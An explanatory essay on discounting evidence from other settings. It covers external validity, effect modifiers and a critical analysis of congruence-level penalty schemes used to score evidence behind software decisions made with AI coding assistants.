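# Discounting evidence from other settings: congruence levels, penalties and external validity

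## What it means to apply a finding in a new setting

Discounting evidence from other settings means reducing a score, an estimate or a weight because the evidence comes from a different place, population or period from the one where someone wants to use it. Doctors do this with trials whose patients differ from their own. Toxicologists do it when they set limits for people from experiments on rats, and charity evaluators do it when they estimate what a programme that worked in one country might achieve in another. The word *discount* covers all these reductions, which go by many names, including penalty, downgrade, safety factor and down-weighting.

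The *source setting* is the place, population, time or system in which researchers gathered the evidence, and the *target setting* is the one in which someone will use the conclusion. The two can differ even when the place is the same. A hospital that relies on its own trial from fifteen years ago is applying the finding in a new setting, because its patients and standard care have changed since then. Statisticians also distinguish cases by how the source and target populations overlap. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) uses "generalizability" when the people studied are a subset of the target population, and "transportability" when at least some of them are outside it.

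The following sections apply each method to the same invented example. A city runs a randomised trial of a tutoring programme, and pupils who receive tutoring score 0.30 standard deviations higher than pupils who do not. If test scores follow a bell curve, this gain would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 62nd percentile. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial on fresh samples of the same city's pupils, is 0.05, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.40. A second city wants to adopt the programme but has no trial of its own. Some methods use a reliability score, R, which rates how well the evidence supports a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. For those methods, the trial has R = 0.8.

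The first city is the source and the second is the target. The standard error of 0.05 measures uncertainty about the effect in the first city only. Enrolling four times as many pupils there would have reduced it to about 0.025, but would have provided no more evidence about whether pupils in the second city respond in the same way.

### Internal and external validity

The standard terms for this problem come from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose 1957 paper "Factors Relevant to the Validity of Experiments in Social Settings" distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the stimulus made "some significant difference in this specific instance" (quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*). External validity concerns how far the result applies beyond that instance.

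Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, turned the distinction into a checklist of twelve threats to a sound conclusion in research on teaching. Eight concern internal validity, such as pupils dropping out of one group faster than the other, or growing older between two tests. The other four concern external validity. For example, a pretest may alert pupils to the lesson that follows, so that the lesson works only on pupils who have taken the pretest. They called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and warned that a feature which strengthens one kind of validity often weakens the other.

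*Internal validity* is how far a study gives the right answer for its own setting, and *external validity* is how far that answer holds in a different one.

Campbell and Stanley argued that statistics can solve problems of internal validity, within the limits of probability, but not those of external validity, because every generalisation extrapolates beyond the sample. Strictly, an experiment shows an effect only for people of the same age, intelligence and region as its participants, at the same moment in history, under the same barometric pressure and with the same orientation in the earth's magnetic field. Researchers generalise by guessing which of these conditions matter for their subject. In research on teaching they ignore the magnetic field and worry about the effect of a pretest, while in research on iron bars they would do the reverse.

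These guesses assume what Campbell and Stanley called the "stickiness" of nature, meaning that the closer two events are in time, space and other measured respects, the more they tend to follow the same laws. Every method that grades the similarity of two settings relies on some version of this assumption. It implies that nearby evidence usually deserves more trust than distant evidence, but it is weak support for a specific number because it doesn't establish how much trust should fall with distance or which of the many possible distances to measure.

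Lee Cronbach, another psychologist, made the question more exact in 1982 by dividing an experiment into four parts: the units that receive the treatment (usually people), the treatments, the observations and the settings. The initials in lowercase, *utos*, stand for what a particular study contained. In capitals, *UTOS* stands for the domain the study was meant to address, and *\*UTOS*, with an asterisk, stands for units, treatments, observations and settings that the researchers did not observe directly. The second city's decision about tutoring concerns *\*UTOS*.

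Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, adopted the four parts, usually calling units "persons" and observations "outcomes", and defined external validity as whether a causal relationship holds when any of them varies. Their example is close to the tutoring case. A reader knows from an experiment how Head Start, the American preschool programme, affected the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s. The reader wants to know whether a programme with partly overlapping goals would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas if it began tomorrow. The children, city, decade, programme and test have all changed, and neither population is broader than the other. A single verdict of "similar" or "different" would hide which of these changes makes the finding less applicable.

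The meanings of these labels have changed. In 1963 external validity included the question of what a treatment or test represents. Thomas Cook and Campbell moved much of that question to a separate heading, construct validity, in 1979, and the boundary between the two changed again in the 2002 book. Cronbach used "internal validity" to mean something else and thought little of Campbell's version, which in his view applied only to "trivial, past-tense, and local statements". Shadish and colleagues replied that people do infer causes from single cases, as a court does when it decides who killed a victim, and that they need rules for doing it well. Cronbach's complaint has some force for the second city, which needs to know whether tutoring will help its own pupils. But if tutoring did nothing in the first city, there is no effect to carry over. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled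 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) still builds on the 2002 book's four-part validity framework.

### Effect modifiers

Most differences between two settings don't affect whether a finding applies in both. The ones that matter involve an *effect modifier*, a feature of people or places that changes the size of an effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men and raises it by half in women. Sex may then be an effect modifier, and even a well-run study of men would be a poor guide to the risk in women.

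The same thing happens in milder form when the source and target contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in older patients and 4 points in younger ones. The average drop will be 8 points in a trial with equal numbers of each, but should be 6 in a clinic where only a quarter of the patients are older. The trial was sound, and the drug has the same effect on each age group in both places. According to Degtiar and Rose, when the distribution of effect modifiers differs between the study and the target population, the two average effects will differ, and the study's figure may be too high or too low. If age doesn't change the effect, a difference in patients' ages is no reason to discount the result.

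Whether something counts as a modifier can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If a treatment cuts a risk from 20 percent to 10 percent in one town and from 4 percent to 2 percent in another, it halves the risk in both, but the absolute reduction shrinks from ten percentage points to two. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) makes this point about modifiers in general. It matters for discounts because an analyst who carries over the ratio from the first town will make a different prediction for the second than one who carries over the difference.

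Modifiers can also stay hidden because they are details that no table comparing the settings would list. Shadish and colleagues recount the case of Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston in the 1990s. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from his laboratory. They succeeded only after travelling to Boston to learn how to make, transport and store the drug, and where and at what angle to inject it.

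### What a discount can act on

A discount can apply to a grade or score, to the estimated size of the effect, or to the weight and uncertainty attached to that estimate. People often treat these different adjustments as interchangeable.

A grade or score expresses confidence in a claim. Schemes built on congruence levels, which grade how well source and target match, subtract from the confidence score R. Under GRADE, the rating system widely used in medicine, reviewers can lower the certainty of evidence from "high" to "moderate". Neither adjustment measures how large the effect will be. An R of 0.8 could accompany a gain of 0.30 standard deviations or one of 0.03, and multiplying 0.30 by 0.8 gives a number with no clear meaning. Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so the score applies to a conclusion rather than a study. One trial can therefore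 give different degrees of support to the conclusion that tutoring raised test scores in the first city and the conclusion that it will raise them in the second.

The estimate is the analyst's best guess at the size of the effect. Analysts usually adjust it with a *multiplier*, so that a multiplier of 0.66 keeps 66 percent of the effect. This is appropriate when there is a reason to expect a smaller effect in the target setting, such as when the programme there is a cheaper version with half the sessions. But a multiplier between 0 and 1 cannot turn a benefit into a harm, and Shadish and colleagues argue that the contingencies that matter most are usually those that reverse an effect, so that a treatment which helps in one place does harm in another.

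Uncertainty is a separate matter again. Let the effect in the target equal the effect in the source plus some unknown difference. If that difference averages *m* and has a standard deviation of *s*, and if it is independent of the sampling error in the source, then

expected effect in the target = source estimate + *m*

variance in the target = (standard error)² + *s*²

When there is no reason to expect the target effect to be larger or smaller, *m* is zero, so the expected effect stays the same while the uncertainty grows. Suppose the blood-pressure drug's average drop of 8 points has a standard error of 1. A hospital abroad suspects that its own average could differ by a few points in either direction, so it sets *s* at 3. Its best guess is still 8, but the standard error rises to the square root of 10, about 3.2, and the 95 percent interval widens from roughly 6 to 10 to roughly 2 to 14.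 The chance that the true drop is under 3 points rises from almost zero to about 6 percent. This matters to a hospital that would regret using a weak drug, but not to one that cares only about the average benefit.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, show with real data that adjusting an estimate can make it larger but less certain. They reanalysed eight studies of a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, only one of them a randomised trial, and asked assessors to judge how far each was biased and how far it differed from the British setting of interest. Adjusting for these judgements moved the combined estimate about 10 percent further from zero and almost tripled its variance. A flat percentage cut to the estimate could not produce both changes. The changes reflect flaws within the studies as well as differences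 from the target setting, so they do not isolate the effect of applying the findings in a new setting.

Greater uncertainty about whether a trial applies to the target setting justifies a smaller estimate only if the analyst already believed that programmes of this kind do very little. The analyst then combines that belief with the trial, and the less informative the trial is about the target, the closer the combined estimate moves to zero. If the trial is the only evidence and the analyst has no prior view, lowering its weight leaves the estimate unchanged, because the average of a single number is that number. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, likewise treat correcting an estimate for bias and reducing a study's weight as distinct operations, though analysts often perform both.

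### Judging quality and fit separately

Randomised microcredit trials are good studies that may still fit a new setting badly. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, consider how well experiments in six countries could predict the effect of small loans on household revenues in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Randomisation makes each trial a credible guide to its own country, but interest rates, loan sizes and the promotion of the loans differ between countries, and any of these may change the effect. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, and the analysis must estimate nine country-level terms, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined even if every trial's result is known perfectly. Recruiting more borrowers in the original countries would make each result more precise but would not add a sixth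 comparison.

A single score for "evidence quality" would put these trials somewhere between excellent and doubtful, and would give the same middling mark to a careless study carried out in Bosnia. But the careless study needs better methods, whereas the foreign trials need data on Bosnia or an argument about how loan terms affect borrowers. Fit also changes with each new user, while a study's quality stays the same. The tutoring trial, for example, fits some cities better than others.

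Campbell and Stanley saw the same split between rigour and applicability in schools. Outside researchers produced results that were "rigorous but not applicable", while teachers experimenting in their own classrooms produced results that were applicable but probably untrue. Villner and Bottai describe a similar pattern in medicine, where randomised trials generally have low internal bias and high external bias, and observational studies tend towards the opposite. Degtiar and Rose note that the error from an unrepresentative trial can exceed the error from confounding (prior differences between treated and untreated people) in an observational study.

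Assessors need to take care to keep the two judgements separate, because one defect can affect both. If a study recruits different kinds of people into its treatment and control groups, and neither group resembles the target population, an assessor may easily penalise it twice for the same fault. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues have assessors define the target question and then write a short protocol for an idealised version of each study, the one its investigators would have run with no internal flaws. Internal bias is the difference between the actual study and the idealised one. External bias is the difference between the idealised study and the target question, which assessors sort into differences of population, intervention, control and outcome. Different people can assess the two biases, and Turner and colleagues suggest that a statistician or epidemiologist lead on internal bias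 and a clinician on external bias. For the tutoring trial, assessing internal bias requires someone who can read a trial report, and assessing external bias requires someone who knows the second city's schools.

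## Four congruence levels with fixed penalties

Congruence levels sort evidence into four grades of fit, each with a fixed penalty to subtract from the evidence's score. Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose the scheme for software teams that work with AI coding assistants. Their January 2026 position paper, *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, starts with the everyday case of a developer who asks an assistant whether to use Redis or Memcached, two systems for keeping data in fast memory, and builds on the answer without knowing what it is based on. When a software update or a change of servers later undermines the reason for the choice, nobody goes back to check.

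Their remedy builds on the First Principles Framework (FPF), a specification for structured reasoning developed by Anatoly Levenchuk. Every claim behind a decision is recorded with its formality (how rigorously it is expressed), its scope (where it applies) and its reliability score, R. Software calculates R from the evidence, and people never enter it themselves. The congruence level (CL) determines how much R falls when the evidence has a different scope from the claim.

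| Level | Match between source and target | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL3 | Same context | Internal test on the target hardware | None |
| CL2 | Similar context | Same architecture, different scale | 10 percent |
| CL1 | Different context | External benchmark | 40 percent |
| CL0 | No match | Unrelated domain | 90 percent |

The percentages are points on the R scale. A 10 percent penalty subtracts 0.10 from the score, regardless of its size, and the result cannot fall below zero.

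### Grading one piece of evidence

Suppose a team has timed its service on a developer's laptop and wants to know whether it will be fast enough in production. The team first writes down the scope of the claim. Gilda and Gilda write scope as a path with tags, so the claim's scope is "perf [prod, arm64]", meaning performance on production servers with ARM processors. The benchmark's scope is "perf [dev, x86]", meaning performance on a development machine with a different family of processor.

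The team then compares the two scopes to pick a level. CL3 does not apply because neither the hardware nor the environment matches. CL2 covers the same architecture at a different scale, but the architecture has changed. CL0 seems too harsh for a test of the same software. That leaves CL1, which has a penalty of 0.40 in the table. If the benchmark had an R of 0.9, it now counts for 0.5.

The team chose CL1 by elimination. Gilda and Gilda use the laptop as an example of evidence that "transfers poorly" but do not give it a level, and their example for CL1 is an external benchmark, whereas the team ran its own. Their descriptions of the levels mix who ran the test with what they ran it on. Later in the paper, they describe CL3 as evidence from the same organisation on the same infrastructure, and CL1 as a public benchmark. If an outside laboratory tested the service on identical servers, its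 evidence would be CL1 based on who ran the test but close to CL3 based on the servers used.

The tutoring trial studied pupils in the first city, taught by the tutors there in the year of the trial, but the claim is about pupils in the second city next year, taught by whatever tutors that city can hire. An official who sees the two school systems as similar but different in size would choose CL2, lowering the trial's R from 0.8 to 0.7. A colleague who sees the trial as an outside study from a different context would choose CL1, lowering R to 0.4. CL0, which might suit a claim about job training for adults, subtracts 0.9, and because the result would be negative, R becomes 0. None of these penalties changes the estimated gain of 0.30 standard deviations.

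Sometimes a team can remove the mismatch instead of discounting for it. In one of Gilda and Gilda's examples, a team relies on a payment company's documentation from October 2023 for the claim that sending the same request twice will not charge a customer twice. The company has since released a version dated August 2024, which the recorded scope doesn't cover. Someone reads the new documentation, finds that the guarantee still holds and updates the scope, which is much better than applying a penalty of 0.10 or 0.40.

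### What the levels grade

In Levenchuk's specification, FPF's *Trust & Assurance Calculus (F–G–R with Congruence)*, pattern B.3, instead uses the same four labels to grade the link between two parts of an argument or a machine. In a safety claim about a battery pack, for example, the calibration of the temperature sensors has CL2 and the thermal contact between components has CL1, although all the parts are in the same pack and no evidence comes from elsewhere. When a reviewer combines medical studies that measured an outcome on different scales, the level describes how reliable the conversion between the scales is.

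The wording of the levels fits this purpose. An earlier copy of FPF's text labels CL0 to CL3 "weak guess", "plausible mapping", "validated mapping" and "verified equivalence". The version of 17 June 2026 changes only the first label, to "tentative guess". These labels describe how much someone has done to establish a connection, whereas the table in the position paper describes how alike two contexts are.

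The two scales can give the same trial different levels. Suppose the tutoring cities look much alike, with similar schools, incomes and class sizes, but nobody has examined whether the programme would work the same way in both. The trial gets CL2 on Gilda and Gilda's table but only CL0 or CL1 on Levenchuk's ladder, because the link is a guess or at best a plausible mapping. Now suppose the cities differ in many ways, but researchers have worked out which differences matter and confirmed their predictions in a pilot. The link is then a validated mapping, even though the contexts still differ. Under pattern B.3 the second city can therefore raise the level by investigating, and Levenchuk lists ways to do this, such as aligning units and verifying interfaces.

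Pattern B.3 also does not set specific penalties. It treats congruence as an ordinal scale, which orders the levels without defining the distances between them, so users may not average or subtract the levels themselves. A penalty function converts each level into a deduction from R. Any penalty table is acceptable if the function is bounded and the penalty falls as the level rises.

A companion text, FPF's *Reliability R in the F–G–R triad*, requires anyone who publishes a reduced score to name the penalty table that produced it, so that others can repeat the calculation. In a sample entry where the weakest link between contexts is at CL2, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. The total deduction is 0.15, compared with the 0.10 that Gilda and Gilda's table would deduct at that level. The companion text also restricts which evidence can be used before any penalty is calculated. Evidence at CL1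 typically needs an explicit waiver, and evidence at CL0 is inadmissible. Under that rule, the tutoring trial would receive its score of 0.4 at CL1 only if someone had approved a waiver.

Users may also have to narrow the claim itself. In the companion text's worked example, a laboratory finds that an adhesive keeps at least 85 percent of its strength on aluminium for two hours at 120 to 150 °C. A factory wants to use the finding, but the correction between the laboratory's equipment and its own has a bias of up to 2 °C either way. The factory narrows the claim to 122 to 148 °C, then subtracts the CL2 penalty from R. Gilda and Gilda's formula only subtracts the penalty, so it would leave the temperature range unchanged.

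Another part of the specification, FPF's *Alignment & Bridge across Contexts*, contains another ladder. It grades how closely a term in one field matches a term in another, such as "accuracy" in measurement science and "accuracy" in data quality. The table below compares the three ladders.

| Level | Match between contexts | Link between two parts | Match between two meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL3 | Same | Verified equivalence | Near-identity |
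| CL2 | Similar | Validated mapping | Translatable |
| CL1 | Different | Plausible mapping | Comparable |
| CL0 | No match | Tentative guess | Opposed |

### Contrary evidence and irrelevant evidence

ForgePlan's *R_eff*, an article on a tool that scores software decisions, uses penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and describes CL0 as an "opposed or unrelated context". The word "opposed" may come from the ladder for meanings. It is a reasonable description of two terms that people define in contrast to each other, but applied to evidence it puts a finding that contradicts the decision in the same grade as a finding that has nothing to do with it. A trial in which tutoring lowered scores should make the second city less willing to adopt the programme, while a trial of a new crop variety should not affect its willingness at all.

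ForgePlan has a separate field for the direction of the evidence. According to its manual, *Evidence & R_eff Scoring*, evidence that supports a decision starts at 1.0, evidence that weakens it at 0.5 and evidence that refutes it at 0. The tool then subtracts the congruence penalty. In the manual's example, a team choosing the database LanceDB finds a comment on the forum Hacker News that raises doubts about using it in production. The comment weakens the case, so it starts at 0.5, and because it comes from outside it has CL1 and ends at 0.1. If the same doubt had come from the team's own production test, at CL3, it would have stayed at 0.5. ForgePlan gives the whole decision the score of its lowest item, so a doubt lowers the decision's score more when it comes from a setting less like the team's own.

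Another drawback of replacing R with these starting values is that the score no longer includes any judgement of internal validity. Every supporting study starts at 1.0, however careful its methods, so the tutoring trial and a sloppy before-and-after comparison from the same city would both score 0.9 at CL2 and 0.6 at CL1.

Gilda and Gilda's version keeps that judgement but doesn't fully avoid the first problem. On their scale, a score near zero can also mean that a test went against the claim, because they give a falsified claim a score of 0.05 and describe zero as disproof. When an unrelated study drops from 0.8 to 0 at CL0, a later reader can't tell from the number alone whether the study was irrelevant or showed the claim to be false. It is safer to leave unrelated evidence out of the calculation, much as the companion text does by making it inadmissible.

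Other tools vary the scheme further. NeoLabHQ's *fpf*, a plugin for AI coding assistants, has only CL3, CL2 and CL1, and gives their penalties in words: none, minor and significant. Its developers based it on quint-code, a tool that has since become Haft. Haft still attaches all four levels to evidence, along with expiry dates, but its introductory documentation does not list penalty values. The same CL1 label may therefore affect an item's score differently from one tool to another.

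### What the numbers rest on

Gilda and Gilda present no data to support the penalties of 10, 40 and 90 percent, do not derive them from a model, and do not explain why the steps between levels grow from 10 points to 30 and then to 50. Much of the paper's mathematics concerns how to combine several scores after the penalties are applied, and its theorems would also hold for other penalties.

The choice of penalties affects decisions. Invented penalties of 5, 20 and 60 percent would also satisfy pattern B.3, and would reduce the tutoring trial's score of 0.8 to 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. In ForgePlan's manual, 0.5 is the lowest adequate score. At CL1, the trial's score would be adequate under the invented penalties, at 0.6, but is too low under the published ones, at 0.4.

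The paper does contain an audit, but it covers expired evidence. Gilda and Gilda reviewed 62 architectural decisions in two of their own projects, a web application with one developer and a group of small connected services with two. They treated evidence as valid for 60 days in the first project and 45 in the second, and counted the decisions whose evidence had expired within about two months. There were 14 (23 percent), seven in each project. Twelve had already been discovered during incidents or while developers were restructuring the code, and the other two were discovered only in the audit.

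The scheme handles the age of evidence separately from the congruence levels, by resetting any expired item to 0.1. The audit therefore could not show whether 10 points is the right penalty for evidence from a similar context, or 40 for evidence from a different one. Even on the age of evidence, the audit is weak. As Gilda and Gilda acknowledge, shorter validity periods would automatically produce more stale evidence, and they had no independent record of when any decision had actually become wrong.

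They also tested the software that calculates the scores, using 10,000 random cases for each of five properties. The tests checked, for example, that R always stays between 0 and 1 and that better evidence never lowers it. Every test passed, which is good evidence that the program follows its formulas. The tests don't show whether the penalties are the right size, because the program would also have passed with a penalty of 20 percent at CL1.

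Whether data could test the penalties depends on what R means. Pattern B.3 describes R as how likely a claim is to hold under stated conditions. If R is a probability, then among claims whose evidence had an R of 0.8 and came from a different context, about 40 percent should hold in the target context. A software company could collect a few hundred such claims, rerun the benchmarks on its own servers and count how many held. If 70 percent did, the penalty would be about 30 points too severe. But the companion text describes R as the strength of the warrant for a claim and warns against treating it as truth. On that reading, no success rate could show that a 40 percent penalty is right or wrong, and the figure is a convention.

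Gilda and Gilda call for a collection of past decisions with known outcomes to learn better rules for combining evidence. The same records could also be used to estimate the penalties.

### The case for the scheme

The main argument for congruence levels is that teams handle evidence badly without them. Gilda and Gilda describe teams that come to remember an AI assistant's suggestion and a proper load test as equally good evidence. They give a similar example from automated chemistry, where a laboratory agent takes reagent concentrations from published work done under different conditions and doesn't record whether a value was "validated in our setup" or merely worked somewhere similar. A stated level makes the discount explicit, so other people can audit it. A colleague who thinks the laptop benchmark should have been rated CL2 can point to the entry and say why, which is hard to do when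 there is only an unspoken sense that the test was probably good enough.

The scheme is also deliberately cautious. Gilda and Gilda write that they "prefer false conservatism to false confidence". That preference makes most sense where better evidence is easy to get. A low score for the laptop benchmark gives the team a reason to repeat it on a production server, which might take an afternoon. For the second city, better evidence means another trial and perhaps another school year without tutoring, so an excessive penalty could do its pupils considerable harm. Gilda and Gilda suggest that the framework applies to any field in which evidence expires, including medicine and law, but they don't adjust the penalties for the harm that too much caution could do there.

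Gilda and Gilda answer several objections, including that the framework is over-engineered because most teams already keep short written records of their decisions and find them sufficient. They partly agree, and advise against using it for trivial, easily reversed choices, such as which library should format dates. They would keep it for choices such as a database or a login system, where a hidden assumption can do damage for years. This limit is sensible, but their evidence for it is the audit of expired evidence, which supports keeping dates on records more than it supports grading contexts.

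Gilda and Gilda consider the strongest objection to be that the framework's layers are philosophically naive. FPF sorts claims into conjectures, claims that have passed a logical check and claims that have passed an empirical test. Critics in the tradition of Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, philosophers who doubted that science advances by orderly steps, would reply that a claim can be partly verified, or true in one context and false in another. Gilda and Gilda concede that a load test may miss the traffic patterns of real use. They answer that the top layer records only that "we ran a test and it passed", and that scope and congruence levels qualify that result by context.

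That is a fair answer about the layers, but it relies heavily on the congruence levels. If a test passed under unrealistic traffic, the only protection against trusting its result too much in production is the congruence level someone chose and the penalty attached to it, which nobody has measured.

### What two raters would need in order to agree

The value of an auditable grade depends on whether a second person would have given the same one. ForgePlan's own material shows how easily grades diverge. The article on R_eff defines CL2 as evidence from a staging environment (a copy of the live system for testing), but its worked example grades a staging benchmark CL3. It also grades a test on a single machine CL0, whereas ruling out the other levels with Gilda and Gilda's table put the laptop at CL1. The manual lists "benchmark run in this project" as an example of CL3, but later warns that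 a benchmark run once on someone's laptop does not qualify.

A rater can also avoid the comparison. ForgePlan lets users tag evidence by source and converts the tags into levels. In its examples, the team's own production benchmark gets CL3, a prototype from a sibling team gets CL2 and a vendor's documentation gets CL1. If someone has also entered a level by hand, the lower of the two applies. Raters would agree closely on such tags, because two people can usually agree on who wrote a document. But authorship doesn't determine how similar the settings are, since a vendor may have tested on exactly the hardware that the team plans to buy.

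To agree about fit, the raters first need to assess the same claim, stated in the same detail. The same evidence can deserve different levels for "tutoring works" and "tutoring will raise mathematics scores in our secondary schools next year". The raters also need a list of features to compare. These should be the likely effect modifiers, which for tutoring might include the pupils' starting level, the tutors' training and the help pupils already receive. They need a rule for mixed cases as well. If the pupils match closely but the tutors do not, one rater may average the two impressions and settle on CL2, while another goes by the worst mismatch and chooses CL1. Finally, they must know whether they are grading how similar the cities are or how thoroughly someone has checked the connection.

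FPF's ladder for meanings has rules that would help here. A rater who assigns a level of 2 or below must state at least one counter-example, a case in which treating the two things as the same would mislead. A rater who assigns a level of 3 must list the essential properties that match. For the tutoring trial, a rater who chose CL2 might write that many pupils in the second city already attend free after-school lessons, so the programme could add less there. A second rater could check that fact and might decide that it justifies CL1.

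Raters could then test their agreement on a sample of items with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters who each assign CL2 to half the items and CL1 to the rest would agree on 50 percent of them by chance, so if they agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Gilda and Gilda suggest kappa for checking whether software can recognise how the parts of an argument depend on one another, but report no such test for congruence levels. Some disagreements affect a score much more than others because the penalties are unevenly spaced. Unless the score is held at its floor of zero, confusing CL3 with CL2 changes it by 0.10, CL2 with CL1 by 0.30, and CL1 with CL0 by 0.50.

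## How subtraction, floors and the weakest-link rule change a score

The congruence-level scheme subtracts a fixed penalty from R and stops at zero, which Gilda and Gilda write as

adjusted R = max(0, R − penalty)

where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers. Many readers would take the "40%" penalty for evidence from a different context (CL1) to mean keeping 60 percent of the score, rather than subtracting 0.40. Keeping 60 percent is a different calculation, and it treats weak evidence much more gently.

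| R before | Subtract 0.4 | Share lost by subtracting | Multiply by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 44 percent | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 50 percent | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 percent | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 percent | 0.24 |

The two calculations agree only when R is 1. When R is 0.9, they differ by 0.04, which would rarely change a decision. When R is 0.4, subtraction leaves no support, while multiplication leaves 0.24.

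*Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, an April 2026 follow-up by Gilda and Gilda, writes the penalties as −0.1 and −0.4, which removes the ambiguity. It also adds multipliers for how well someone has checked a result. A self-reported result keeps 60 percent of its score, one with a script attached keeps 85 percent, and one that an outsider has reviewed keeps 95 percent. The order matters when both a penalty and a multiplier apply, but the paper does not specify one. A self-reported external benchmark with R = 0.8 ends at 0.08 if the team multiplies by 0.6 before subtracting 0.4, and at 0.24 if it subtracts first.

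If R is a probability, each calculation corresponds to an assumption about how failures overlap. Suppose a finding has an 80 percent chance of being right in its source setting, and findings of this kind have a 60 percent chance of carrying over. If the two are independent, the chance that the finding is right and carries over is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the finding is never both wrong and unable to carry over, the chances of failure add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the chance of success is 0.4. Subtraction therefore gives the lowest chance of success that the two numbers allow. Gilda and Gilda don't make this argument, but it is a reasonable defence of subtraction for a team that wants a worst case. A team that wants a best estimate, and has no reason to think one failure makes the other less likely, should multiply.

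### The floor at zero

Subtraction can produce a negative number, and R has no meaning below zero, so the formula needs a floor at zero. Multiplication doesn't need one, because a multiplier between 0 and 1 never takes a positive score below zero. Subtraction reduces an item to zero if its R is at most 0.1 at CL2, 0.4 at CL1, or 0.9 at CL0.

Items whose scores fall to the floor can no longer be ranked against each other. An unrelated but rigorous trial with R = 0.9 and an unrelated rumour with R = 0.2 both score zero, whereas multiplying by 0.1 would leave 0.09 and 0.02. This hardly matters for unrelated evidence, which nobody should be using anyway. It matters more at CL1, where a team could rerun an external benchmark with better controls, raise its R from 0.15 to 0.4, and still have a score of zero.

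A claim can also rest on other claims, each with its own R and its own penalty for any mismatch. The full formula in Gilda and Gilda's January paper takes the lowest of four values:

- the lowest adjusted score among the pieces of evidence
- the lowest value of (R − penalty) among the supporting claims
- a cap for how far someone has tested the claim, from 0.35 for a conjecture to 1.0 after an empirical test
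- a cap for how formally someone has expressed it, from 0.70 for an informal observation to 1.0 for a formal proof

As printed, the equation has no floor on the value for supporting claims. If a claim with R = 0.3 supports another across a CL1 mismatch, that value is −0.1, and because the formula takes the lowest value, the conclusion also scores −0.1. No score fell below zero in the paper's software tests, so the program probably includes a floor. Gilda and Gilda add the floor to the equation in the April paper.

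The caps can also prevent a penalty from changing the score. Suppose a team has only informal observations, so its claim cannot score above 0.70. If the evidence has an R of 0.9 and comes from a similar context, the CL2 penalty lowers R to 0.8, but the claim scores 0.70 with or without the penalty.

### Expired evidence and the value of 0.1

Gilda and Gilda reset expired evidence to 0.1, whatever its earlier score. A load test that scored 0.9 falls to 0.1, and a test that refuted a claim and scored 0.05 rises to 0.1. They reason that an expired refutation no longer counts as a refutation, and that the honest position is "we no longer know".

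The value 0.1 is meant to mark uncertainty rather than low confidence, but the formulas treat it like any other 0.1. It is just above disproof on the scale. Someone who knew nothing about a claim would not usually give it a 10 percent chance of being true.

The two low values can also place an expired study above a current one. A current study from an unrelated field, with R = 0.8, scores 0 at CL0, while an expired study can score 0.1, so an unrelated study's score may rise when it expires.

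An expired item's final score depends on whether the congruence penalty or expiry comes first. If the team subtracts the penalty first, an expired external benchmark with R = 0.8 at CL1 falls to 0.4, and expiry then sets it to 0.1. If expiry comes first, the score becomes 0.1 and the penalty reduces it to zero. The January paper's formulas do not determine the order. ForgePlan puts expiry last, so an expired item scores 0.1 at every congruence level. With expiry first, only evidence from the same context would keep its 0.1, because even the CL2 penalty would reduce a score of 0.1 to zero.

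### The weakest-link rule

Most decisions rest on several pieces of evidence, and the weakest-link rule gives a decision the lowest score among them. In Gilda and Gilda's main example, a team decides to store data in Redis based on a benchmark of its speed (R = 0.95), a forecast of peak traffic taken from a blog post (0.70), and the vendor's documentation on running several servers together (0.90). The mean is 0.85, but the rule gives the decision 0.70 because of the forecast. If the true peak is three times the forecast, the design fails, however good the benchmark was. The forecast is therefore the evidence to improve. Replacing it with a load test on production traffic could raise the decision's score to 0.90.

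The weakest-link rule is designed for arguments in series, where the conclusion needs every premise. Gilda and Gilda's poster *Your reasoning chain has a ceiling* (2026) gives a simple example: all metals conduct electricity (0.95), iron is a metal (0.90), and therefore all iron tools are safe to touch (0.30). The mean score is 0.72 despite the absurd last step, whereas the weakest-link rule scores the argument at the minimum, 0.30.

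FPF's *Part B* compares the weakest-link rule to a pump assembly, in which the weakest pump or connector limits the pressure rating of the whole. The rule works for pressure because each part has a fixed rating and the assembly fails at the lowest one. But it can overstate a probability. If ten parts each have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten last is 35 percent, not the 90 percent the rule would give.

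If scores are read as probabilities, the lowest score is the highest probability that a chain of necessary premises can have. The chain reaches it only if the other premises hold whenever the weakest one does. For the Redis decision, the probability would be 0.60 if the premises failed independently and 0.55 if no two ever failed together. Gilda and Gilda reject multiplying the scores, which gives the 0.60, because it "penalizes more evidence". But when the conclusion needs every premise, each extra premise is another way for it to fail and ought to lower the score. Their scheme is less cautious than it looks because it assumes the worst case when evidence moves between settings but the best case when premises form a chain.

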